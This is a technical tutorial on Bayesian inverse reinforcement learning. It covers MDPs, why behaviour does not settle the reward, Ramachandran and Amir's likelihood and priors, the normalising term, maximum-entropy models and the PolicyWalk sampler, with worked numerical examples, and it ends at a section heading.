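# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a probability distribution over reward functions from demonstrations

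## Markov decision processes, rewards and inferring goals from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to infer what reward it is pursuing. Bayesian IRL assumes that the agent pursues its reward with reasonable competence, and computes the probability of each candidate reward given a record of what the agent did, whereas other methods return a single reward. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at closely similar mathematics.

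### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning and its inverse both start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions the agent can take, and transition probabilities T(s,a,s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. The reward function R assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each state and action. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

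A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so forth. Nobody has to add up the endless series, because the value of a state equals its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, this gives the Bellman equation, here in two lines:

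Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V*(s′), summing over all next states s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a

V*(s) is the optimal value of state s. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it takes an action with the highest optimal Q-value.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two states, hall and dock, and two actions, stay and move, which never fail. The reward is 0 in the hall and 1 at the dock, and γ is 0.9. Staying at the dock for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving there from the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while waiting in the hall for one step first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the robot should go straight to the dock and stay there.

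Computing these numbers for a given reward is the planning step. The simplest method is to guess the values, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, take the result as the new guess and repeat. The guesses always converge, but Rawat and Rust note that they converge slowly when γ is close to 1. The method also requires known transition probabilities.

### The inverse problem and its two uses

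The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir quote his version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that first stated the Bayesian method. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. In MDP terms, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function R. The observer also has a list of state-action pairs from the agent, whom the literature calls the expert.

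Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two uses for an inferred reward function. In reward learning, the reward itself is of interest. A psychologist may want a model of how an animal learns, and a poker program can play better against a fallible human if it has an estimate of how much that opponent values money or particular hands. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is used to find a policy that performs well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this use with highway driving, where a driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from the kerb. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is similar. It is a model with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million Google Maps trips, that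 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

For some tasks, an apprentice can copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. This doesn't work for driving, because traffic differs on every trip and a driver who repeats yesterday's steering will crash. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that the expert's best policy may not be best for a machine with a different body or abilities. A reward transfers better across such differences because the machine can use it to make a new plan.

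The two uses also call for different measures of success. When the aim is to recover the reward itself, success is measured by how close the estimate is to the true reward. For apprenticeship, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favour the loss in value, which is the difference between the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Counting the states in which the two policies disagree would be easier, but a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the whole task. They also distrust direct comparison of rewards, because quite different reward functions can produce identical behaviour.

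### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose that an observer sees the cleaning robot go to the dock and stay there, and knows everything about the robot except its reward. The Bellman equation shows that this policy is optimal whenever R(dock) is at least as large as R(hall). The true rewards, 0 for the hall and 1 for the dock, satisfy this condition, but so do 0 and 1,000, or −5 and −4. A reward of 7 in both states also satisfies it. Any constant reward makes every policy optimal, because the robot collects the same amount whatever it does. The best-known example is a reward of zero in every state.

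More data of the same sort would not determine the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves it undetermined, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit to Russell's 1998 paper.

Even after we exclude constant rewards as trivial, the reward functions that explain an expert's behaviour can represent different, reasonable goals. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state MDP in which the expert's action in one state, s₁, leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at s₁ explains why the expert keeps returning there, but a high reward at s₂ or at s₃ also explains the policy.

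There is also a general recipe for producing rival rewards without end. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward

R′(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any path through the states, except for Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With Φ equal to 5 at the dock and 0 in the hall, the robot earns 4.5 for moving to the dock, 0.5 for each step it stays there, and −4 for leaving. It still goes to the dock and stays. Starting from the hall, it collects a discounted total of 9, half of which now comes from the move to the dock.

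The difference is harmless for predicting this robot in this building, but Rawat and Rust stress that this can change when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the door jams and no longer opens from the hall side. Under the true reward, a robot at the dock stays there. Under R′, which fitted every observation, each push at the jammed door still earns 4.5, for a discounted total of 45 over an infinite future. Leaving the dock to push at the door is then worth −4 + 0.9 × 45 = 36.5, compared with 5 for staying permanently, so the robot leaves its charger and never returns.

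The feasible set is the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, address the problem that these rewards may lead to different policies in a new setting. Without further information, someone has to supply a criterion for choosing which policy to deploy. Some extra observations shrink the set, as Cao and colleagues (2021) showed for an agent observed in two sufficiently different environments.

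### Two ways of settling on one answer

In 2000 Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the feasible set exactly and then proposed a rule for picking one member of it. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method in full. Write R as a list with one number per state, P for the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, Pₐ for the table when the agent takes some other action a, and I for the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if

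(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The vector (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the state values under the expert's policy, so the condition compares the average value of the next state after the expert's action with the average after the alternative. Among the rewards that satisfy it, Ng and Russell choose the one with the largest margin, which is the sum over all states of the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best action. They keep each reward within a fixed bound, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit, and they penalise the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions that are zero in most states. The problem is linear or nearly so, and a computer can solve it quickly. On a 16-by-16 grid, Zhu and colleagues needed 1.65 seconds, and the optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the true one in 94 per cent of the states.

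That is a good result, but the margin comes from the method, and the expert's behaviour contains no evidence for it. For the cleaning robot with rewards bounded by 1, the rule returns −1 for the hall and +1 for the dock if the penalty is small, and zero for both if it is large. Neither answer is correct, and nothing the robot did suggests that the hall has a negative reward. The rule also assumes that the expert is faultless. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is likely to return the useless all-zero reward when the recorded actions conflict, as they do when an animal pursues several subgoals in turn.

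Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance rather than find the true reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car". The value of a policy then depends only on its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If an apprentice's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, including the unknown true weights. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then plans with those weights and adds the resulting policy. It repeats this until the margin falls below ε. It then mixes the policies to match the expert's feature expectations, or a human designer chooses among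 them. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The learned policies reproduced every style. However, for the style "drive in the middle lane and ignore all other cars", the learned reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although the description ranks neither side lane above the other. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. This hardly matters if the goal is only to imitate the driver, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the driver values or to use the reward on a different road.

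### Bayes' rule and sampling

The Bayesian alternative keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It begins with a prior P(R), the observer's belief about the reward before seeing any behaviour. It also needs a likelihood P(D | R), the probability that an expert with reward R would have produced the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief after the data:

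P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Suppose the cleaning robot has one of three possible rewards: one favours the dock, one favours the hall, and one is zero everywhere. The observer gives each a prior probability of one third. The robot sometimes makes mistakes, so it chooses the dock nine times in ten if its reward favours the dock, once in ten if its reward favours the hall, and half the time if it is indifferent. (The 2007 method calculates such probabilities from the Q-values, using a formula that gives better actions higher probabilities.) The robot is in the hall and moves to the dock. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 60 per cent for the dock reward, 7 per cent for the hall reward and 33 per cent for indifference. At the next step the robot stays at the dock, and the probabilities become 76, 1 and 23 per cent.

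Each sensible action thus makes the all-zero reward less probable, so nobody has to exclude it in advance. This happens because, under a likelihood that allows for mistakes, an indifferent robot would rarely act so consistently. Bayes' rule cannot separate two rewards that predict exactly the same behaviour. Their likelihoods are equal for any data, so their relative probability stays where the prior put it, and the posterior can only show the ambiguity between them.

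Rescaling requires P(D), which is a sum over all possible reward functions. The sum is easy to compute for three candidates but infeasible when every state has its own reward. Even if each of 16 states could have only ten reward levels, there would be 10¹⁶ reward functions, each requiring a planning step.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the sum by drawing samples from the posterior with a random walk through the space of rewards. From the current reward R, the algorithm proposes a neighbour R′ with the same probability as it would propose R from R′. If R′ has a higher posterior probability than R, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves there with probability P(R′ | D) / P(R | D) or stays at R for another step. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the rewards visited approximates the posterior mean.

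The decision at each step uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities. Both contain the divisor P(D), which cancels, leaving prior times likelihood at R′ divided by prior times likelihood at R. Ramachandran and Amir rely on this cancellation because P(D) is hard to compute. For the robot, after the two observations, the ratio of prior times likelihood for the dock reward to that for indifference is 0.81 to 0.25. A walk at the dock reward therefore accepts a proposed move to indifference 31 per cent of the time, and it always accepts a proposed move back. Moves in the two directions balance only when the walk spends 0.31 times as long at indifference as at the dock reward, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

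The random walk has to run until its position barely depends on where it started, and how long that takes depends on the shape of the posterior. The algorithm also has to update its solution of the MDP for every reward function R′ it proposes, because the likelihood of R′ depends on the Q-values under R′.

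## 2007: a probability distribution over rewards

### A model of a fallible expert

Every step of that random walk needs a likelihood, which depends on a model of how the expert behaves. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's reward function R comes from a prior that the observer knows. The expert acts in an MDP with this reward, and the observer records k state-action pairs, (s₁,a₁) to (sₖ,aₖ). The expert must try to maximise its total reward and follow a policy that stays fixed over time, but how it found that policy does not matter. This includes an agent that learned by trial and error, even imperfectly, if it has stopped learning, but excludes one that still takes occasional random actions to explore.

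Because the policy never changes, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single steps. The state-action pairs are not strictly independent, since each action helps determine the next state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the actions as independent given the Q-values, and includes the transition probability of every step in the full likelihood. Those transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel from the posterior.

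For a single step, Ramachandran and Amir reason that the expert is looking for the action with the highest Q*. A higher Q*(s,a) should therefore make action a more likely, and the effect should be stronger the more the observer trusts the expert's skill. They choose an exponential form:

P((s,a) | R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Z

Here β is the rationality coefficient and Z is a normalising term, which is there to make the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the steps together adds up the exponents, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior proportional to

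exp(β × [Q*(s₁,a₁) + … + Q*(sₖ,aₖ)]) × P(R) / Z,

where Z now stands for the product of the normalising terms of all the steps.

For a given β, the odds between two actions in the same state depend only on the gap between their Q-values. With β = 2, an action that is better by 1 is 7.4 times as likely as the alternative, and one that is better by 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear. The observer has to fix β in advance, and its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so a reward function twice as large with half the β predicts exactly the same behaviour.

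With this model, the observer can start from a few observed steps by an expert who may make mistakes, whereas the basic method of Ng and Russell requires a faultless expert's complete policy. The observer can also combine evidence from several experts.

### One reward per state, and four priors

The reward in the 2007 model is a list of N numbers, one for each state, each with an absolute value of at most Rmax. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states rather than actions, both to avoid overfitting and because demonstrations usually carry little information about the value of particular actions.

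Most later work instead uses Abbeel and Ng's linear reward, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s), in which only the weights w are unknown. The 2007 form is the special case with one indicator feature per state, where φᵢ(s) is 1 in state i and 0 elsewhere, so wᵢ is the reward of state i. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim divide a 24 by 24 grid into regions and give each region one weight. Using 36 regions leaves 36 unknown weights, whereas using 576 gives every cell its own weight, as in the 2007 form.

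Later papers sometimes blur the distinction between state rewards and feature weights. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Ramachandran and Amir as averaging the sampled feature weights, but they average the rewards of states. The mean reward is the same either way, because averaging a weighted sum of fixed features gives the same result as averaging the weights first. But using feature weights instead of a separate reward for each state greatly changes what the observer can learn, because when sixteen cells share a weight, evidence about one cell also counts for the other fifteen.

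With a separate number for each state, the prior has a lot to do. When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir give every state the same distribution and treat the states as independent. They propose four distributions:

- The uniform prior makes every value between −Rmax and Rmax equally probable. It suits an observer who knows nothing except the range. For an observer who does not want to name a range, they suggest an "improper" prior that gives every reward function the same weight, although such weights cannot add up to 1.
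- The Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) for a reward r, suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards.
- The Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), is meant for the same problems.
- The Beta prior, proportional to 1/√((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)), suits planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

Ramachandran and Amir offer the Gaussian and the Laplace as alternative priors. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace puts 13 per cent of its probability within 0.1 of zero and 1.4 per cent more than 3 away from it, compared with 8 per cent and 0.3 per cent for the Gaussian. The Laplace therefore better describes a world in which nearly all states have rewards near zero and a few have large ones. Its logarithm also gives the same penalty that Ng and Russell had placed on the total size of the rewards. Ramachandran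 and Amir state that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and completely known.

The Beta prior fits its purpose less well than the description suggests. It covers only rewards from 0 to Rmax, with 20 per cent of its probability in the lowest tenth of that range and another 20 per cent in the highest tenth. It therefore favours rewards near the two extremes, but it makes goals as likely as states with almost no reward. An observer who thinks that one state in a hundred is a goal needs an asymmetric version, with more of the probability near 0.

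### Three steps to the left

A problem with four candidate reward functions is small enough to work out by hand. An agent begins in a start state with reward 0 and goes left or right, each leading to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The left absorbing state gives a reward of x at every step, and the right one gives y. Each of x and y is 0 or 1, and the observer gives the four combinations equal prior probability, which is a crude version of the Beta prior.

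Let γ = 0.5 and β = 2. Staying on the left for ever is worth x + 0.5x + 0.25x + … = 2x. The agent gets there one step later, so Q*(start, left) = 0 + 0.5 × 2x = x, and in the same way Q*(start, right) = y. If Z is the sum over the two available actions, then

P(left | x,y) = exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + exp(2y)).

The observer watches three separate runs, and the agent goes left each time.

| Reward (x, y) | Probability of one left | Probability of three lefts | Posterior |
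|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.683 | 0.731 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Each posterior is the entry in the column before it divided by that column's total, 0.935. The observer is now only fairly sure that the left side is worth more. Even if β were so large that the expert never erred, seeing the expert go left three times would give (1,0) a probability of only 0.8, because an indifferent agent does the same one time in eight.

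After the agent goes left ten times, the probability of (1,0) is 99.3 per cent, and (0,0) and (1,1) have 0.35 per cent each. If it had gone left five times and right five times, (0,0) and (1,1) would have 49 per cent each. Their probabilities stay equal however much data there is, because moving from (0,0) to (1,1) adds 1 to both Q-values and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

Only the prior can separate (0,0) from (1,1). Suppose the observer thinks that each side has reward 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Then (0,0) starts out 81 times as probable as (1,1). After three lefts, (0,0) is still the most probable at 62 per cent, with (1,0) at 37 per cent. After ten lefts, (1,0) has risen to 97 per cent, but (0,0) is still 81 times as probable as (1,1).

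### The normalising term

The example took Z to be a sum over the two actions, but Ramachandran and Amir do not say what Z sums over. They call it the appropriate normalising constant. In the posterior, they combine it with P(D) into a single constant Z′, which they cancel from the sampler's ratios.

P(D) cancels, but Z does not, because it depends on the Q-values, which change with R. In the left-right problem, Z for one step is 2 under (0,0), 8.4 under (1,0) and 14.8 under (1,1). Even so, the proof that the sampler converges quickly discards Z along with the true constants and uses only the sum of β Q*.

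Without Z, three lefts have the weight exp(6x), which is 403 for (1,0) and (1,1) and 1 for the other two rewards. The posterior probabilities are therefore 49.9 per cent for each of the first two and 0.1 per cent for each of the others. The value of the right side no longer enters the calculation, so the fact that the agent never went there has no effect on the posterior. (1,1) is now 403 times as probable as (0,0), although no behaviour could distinguish them.

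The same thing happens in any MDP. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every optimal Q-value, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) states. This multiplies the unnormalised weight of k observations by exp(βkc/(1−γ)). With ten observations, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, raising all rewards by 0.1 makes the reward function 22,000 times as probable. Raising the reward in any state never lowers a Q-value, so the unnormalised posterior under a uniform prior peaks when every state has the reward Rmax. Every policy is optimal under that constant reward.

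*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) studies the errors caused by skipping the normaliser in robotics, where it is an integral over all the movements a person could have shown and is very tempting to skip. In one example, a robot must learn whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. The "horizontal" reward runs from −5 down to about −13, and the "vertical" reward runs from 0 down to about −1.6. Suppose a person holds the cup exactly horizontal and β is 1. That is the best possible behaviour under the first reward and the worst under the second, yet the first scores it −5 and the second −1.6. The robot therefore gives "horizontal" a probability of 3 per cent without the normaliser, but 95 per cent with the exact normaliser.

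They also prove that ignoring the normaliser is harmless only if it is the same for every reward. For linear rewards with weights of length 1, this requires the feature totals of all possible movements to form a sphere centred on zero, which seldom happens in real tasks. In three simulated tasks with 100 simulated people each, ignoring the normaliser gave the least accurate rewards of the four methods they compared.

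In the setting of 2007 the remedy costs almost nothing. There are only a few actions, and the planning step has already computed their Q-values, so Z is a short sum. Choi and Kim write the likelihood of one step as

P(a | s,R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,b)), summing over all actions b,

and present it as the definition of 2007. The formula is known as a softmax. A constant added to every Q-value in a state multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and cancels. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) prints the same formula, although Hoegerman and Losey list that paper among those that leave the normaliser out. The convergence proof also survives the correction. The logarithm of the softmax likelihood stays within a range of the same order as the expression in the proof, so the bound on the number of steps grows only by a constant factor.

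The improper prior still gives an improper posterior when the likelihood is a softmax. If adding a constant to all rewards changes neither the likelihood nor the prior, the posterior is equally high along an infinite line of reward functions, so its total cannot be scaled to 1. The prior must either bound the rewards or favor small ones.

The softmax also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the left-right problem, an agent with x = 1 and y = 0 goes left 88 per cent of the time, and one with x = 0.1 and y = 0 goes left 55 per cent of the time. The 2018 subgoal paper removes this dependence as well, by replacing Q* with a number between 0 and 1 that rates each action relative to the others. Its likelihood no longer reflects how strong a preference is, which helps if the scale of the rewards is arbitrary but loses information if the frequency of mistakes is meaningful.

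Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) make a more sweeping criticism in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that any likelihood built on Q* may lead to irrational updates of belief, and that nobody had checked whether it does. In their example, one observation has a lower likelihood than another under some reward, yet leaves that reward with a higher posterior probability. Ordinary Bayesian updating allows this, because an observation that is unlikely under one reward still favours it if the observation is even less likely under the alternatives. The criticism is stronger against the formula they print, which is only proportional to exp(β Q*). Dividing by the sum over actions gives a proper probability for each action, and Bayes' rule then applies as it would to any other likelihood. This doesn't establish whether real experts choose actions this way.

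### Why the mean reward gives the best policy

A posterior over rewards does not by itself determine what to do. For reward learning, Ramachandran and Amir use the standard results that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of the estimate and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. After three lefts, the mean is (x, y) = (0.86, 0.14), which is not one of the four candidates, while the median is (1, 0).

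For apprenticeship learning, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines the loss of the apprentice's policy π by how far its value falls below the optimal policy's in each state, V*(s,R) − Vπ(s,R). The apprentice does not know the true reward R, so it wants the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior. It can find this policy by planning once with the posterior mean reward, which avoids the infeasible task of testing every policy against every possible reward.

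The proof starts from the formula for state values that Ng and Russell also used, with P now the table of transition probabilities under π:

Vπ(R) = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

So the value of each state is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state, and they depend on the policy but not on R. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, which means that the expected value of π over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward R̄:

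E[Vπ(s,R)] = Vπ(s,R̄).

The expected loss, added up over all states, is the sum of E[V*(s,R)] minus the sum of Vπ(s,R̄). The apprentice's choice of policy affects only the second sum, which is largest for the policy that is optimal under R̄, because an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. That policy therefore minimises the expected loss.

In the left-right problem, going left is optimal under the mean reward. It is a mistake only under (0,1), so its expected loss in the start state is 0.002, compared with 0.73 for going right.

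Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly, for any p-norm of the losses in different states, which includes the plain sum (p = 1) and the root of the sum of squares (p = 2). Their argument supports only the plain sum, and the general claim is false. A counterexample uses two separate copies of the left-right problem, A and B. With probability 0.6, going right is worth 1 in both copies and going left is worth nothing. With probability 0.4, going left is worth 1 in A and 2 in B, and going right is worth nothing. On average, right is better in A (0.6 against 0.4) and left is better in B (0.8 against 0.6), so the theorem's policy is "right in A, left in B". It loses exactly 1 whichever reward is true. The policy "left in both" loses 1 in each copy with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing. Its expected loss is 1.2 by the plain sum, which is worse than the theorem's policy, but 0.6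 × √2 ≈ 0.85 by the root of the sum of squares, which is better.

The restriction matters little in practice, because people usually care about expected value over some distribution of starting points, and the proof covers any such weighted sum. But the theorem takes the posterior as given and applies only to the average loss. In 2011, Choi and Kim argued for using the single most probable reward instead of the mean.

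### Single actions or whole routes

In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected to the likelihood. Their paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigns probabilities to whole paths. When the outcome of every action is certain, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committed distribution over paths among those that match the expert's average feature totals.

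Their example has three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, the driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives each direction at the first junction a probability of one half, because the best route in each direction is equally good. It then divides the second half between routes 1 and 2, so route 3 gets 50 per cent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. On the return trip, the driver reaches the junctions in a different order, so the action model's probabilities change.

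Researchers who work on labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call this label bias. The action model divides probability only among the options at each junction, so a route with few junctions gets too much. The best route may not be the most probable one. If route 3 is worse than the others by 0.5 and β is 1, the action model gives it 38 per cent and each of the better routes 31 per cent. The path model gives route 3 23 per cent and each of the others 38 per cent.

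Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. The reward was linear in 22 features that describe road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route given its start and destination.

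| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model does better on every measure, and the differences are statistically significant but small. It matches 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 for the action model, and part of that gap comes from how the action model turns its reward into a prediction. If the action model keeps its learned reward but predicts the route with the highest total reward instead of the one it considers most probable, the gap shrinks to about one percentage point. The difference in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms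 are natural, the maximum-entropy model typically gives a driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action model does. That would help an application that has to estimate how likely a driver is to pass a certain street.

The experiment compares two likelihoods, each with one fitted set of weights, so it does not test whether a posterior over rewards is useful. Label bias is a fault only if people choose among whole routes. The action model correctly describes a driver who looks for the best way onward at each junction. The path model also has a drawback, because it still predicts that two thirds of drivers will take route 1 or 2 even if those routes differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass.

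Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that finding the best-fitting reward under the action model is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck on a local peak, and that the result has no performance guarantee. Their own fitting problem is convex when outcomes are certain, and the fitted model matches the expert's feature totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance applies to it. The posterior-mean theorem instead guarantees the best average result, provided that the prior and the likelihood are right.

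The path model of 2008 has a worse problem when actions have random outcomes. It overrates gambles because it multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of the path's random events. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is 0, but the average of exp(2) and exp(−2) is 3.8, which is more than the safe action's exp(1), or 2.7. The model therefore predicts that the expert gambles 58 per cent of the time. The action model with β = 1 uses the expected reward and predicts 27 per cent. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the bias to the method's rewarding the entropy of the environment as well as the entropy of the expert's choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), the agent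 in this kind of model in effect assumes that it has some influence over chance.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows at the time. The result is an action-by-action softmax again, but over different values:

Q_soft(s,a) = the expected V_soft(s′) over the next states s′

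V_soft(s) = R(s) + log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)), summing over all actions a

Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum turns these equations into ordinary planning. The softened version assigns a higher value when several good options are available. At the first junction of the three-route example, the road that later splits in two has a softened value log 2 higher than route 3's, so it is exactly twice as likely to be chosen. Each of the three routes then has probability one third, which removes the label bias. For the choice between the safe action and the gamble, the new model predicts gambling 27 per cent of the time, the same as the action model.

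In the 2007 likelihood, the expert can make a mistake at any step but evaluates each action as if it would never make another. The softened values in the 2010 model also remove this oddity, because they account for the randomness of the expert's later choices.

Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. It returns a single reward, but Bayesian methods can also use its likelihood. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues point out that the Bayesian framework accepts any model of the expert, including the maximum-entropy one, an expert who is perfectly rational apart from rare lapses, or an expert with systematic biases. Each choice changes only the likelihood. In practice, most Bayesian work has continued to use a likelihood based on the optimal Q-values, Q*. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still describe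 the softmax over these values as the standard model.

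## 2007: the PolicyWalk sampler and its convergence guarantee

The posterior mean has no convenient formula, even under a uniform prior, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a random walk through the space of reward functions that keeps track of an optimal policy for the current reward function.

### One step of the walk

With N states, a reward function is a point with N coordinates. PolicyWalk visits only points on a grid, where every coordinate is a whole multiple of a step size δ. Two grid points are neighbours if they differ by δ in exactly one coordinate, so each point has 2N neighbours. PolicyWalk is a version of the Grid Walk, one of the standard methods that Vempala surveys in *Geometric Random Walks* (2005).

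The sampler starts at a random grid point R and finds an optimal policy π for it by policy iteration. Policy iteration computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until no state switches. PolicyWalk then cycles through four steps:

1. Pick a neighbour R′ of R at random. This amounts to picking one state and raising or lowering its reward by δ.
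2. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R′, for every state and action.
3. If some action beats π's choice in any state, run policy iteration under R′, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy π′. Otherwise keep π.
4. Accept or reject R′ by the usual ratio, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D). After a rejection, stay at R with the old policy.

A reward outside the range from −Rmax to Rmax has zero prior probability, so the walk never leaves that range. The published pseudocode returns only the walk's final reward. To estimate the posterior mean, the user averages the rewards over all the steps, as Michini explains in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013).

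In the cleaning robot example, let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, with a step size of 0.5 and a uniform prior between −2 and 2. The observer has seen the robot move from the hall to the dock and then stay there. If the walk is at the true reward, 0 for the hall and 1 for the dock, and proposes raising the hall's reward to 0.5, then under the old policy the hall is now worth 9.5 and the dock is still worth 10. Waiting in the hall would be worth 9.05 and leaving the dock 9.55, so the old policy is still optimal and the sampler does not need to plan again. With the softmax likelihood, the probability of the two observed actions falls from 0.51 to 0.37, and the sampler accepts the proposal with probability 0.74.

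Suppose the walk has reached a reward of 1 in both states and proposes 1.5 for the hall. Staying in the hall is then worth 10.95 and moving to the dock 10.5, so the old policy fails the check. One round of switching produces the new optimal policy of going to the hall and staying there. The sampler accepts the proposed reward 61 per cent of the time and otherwise discards the new policy.

### What the old policy saves

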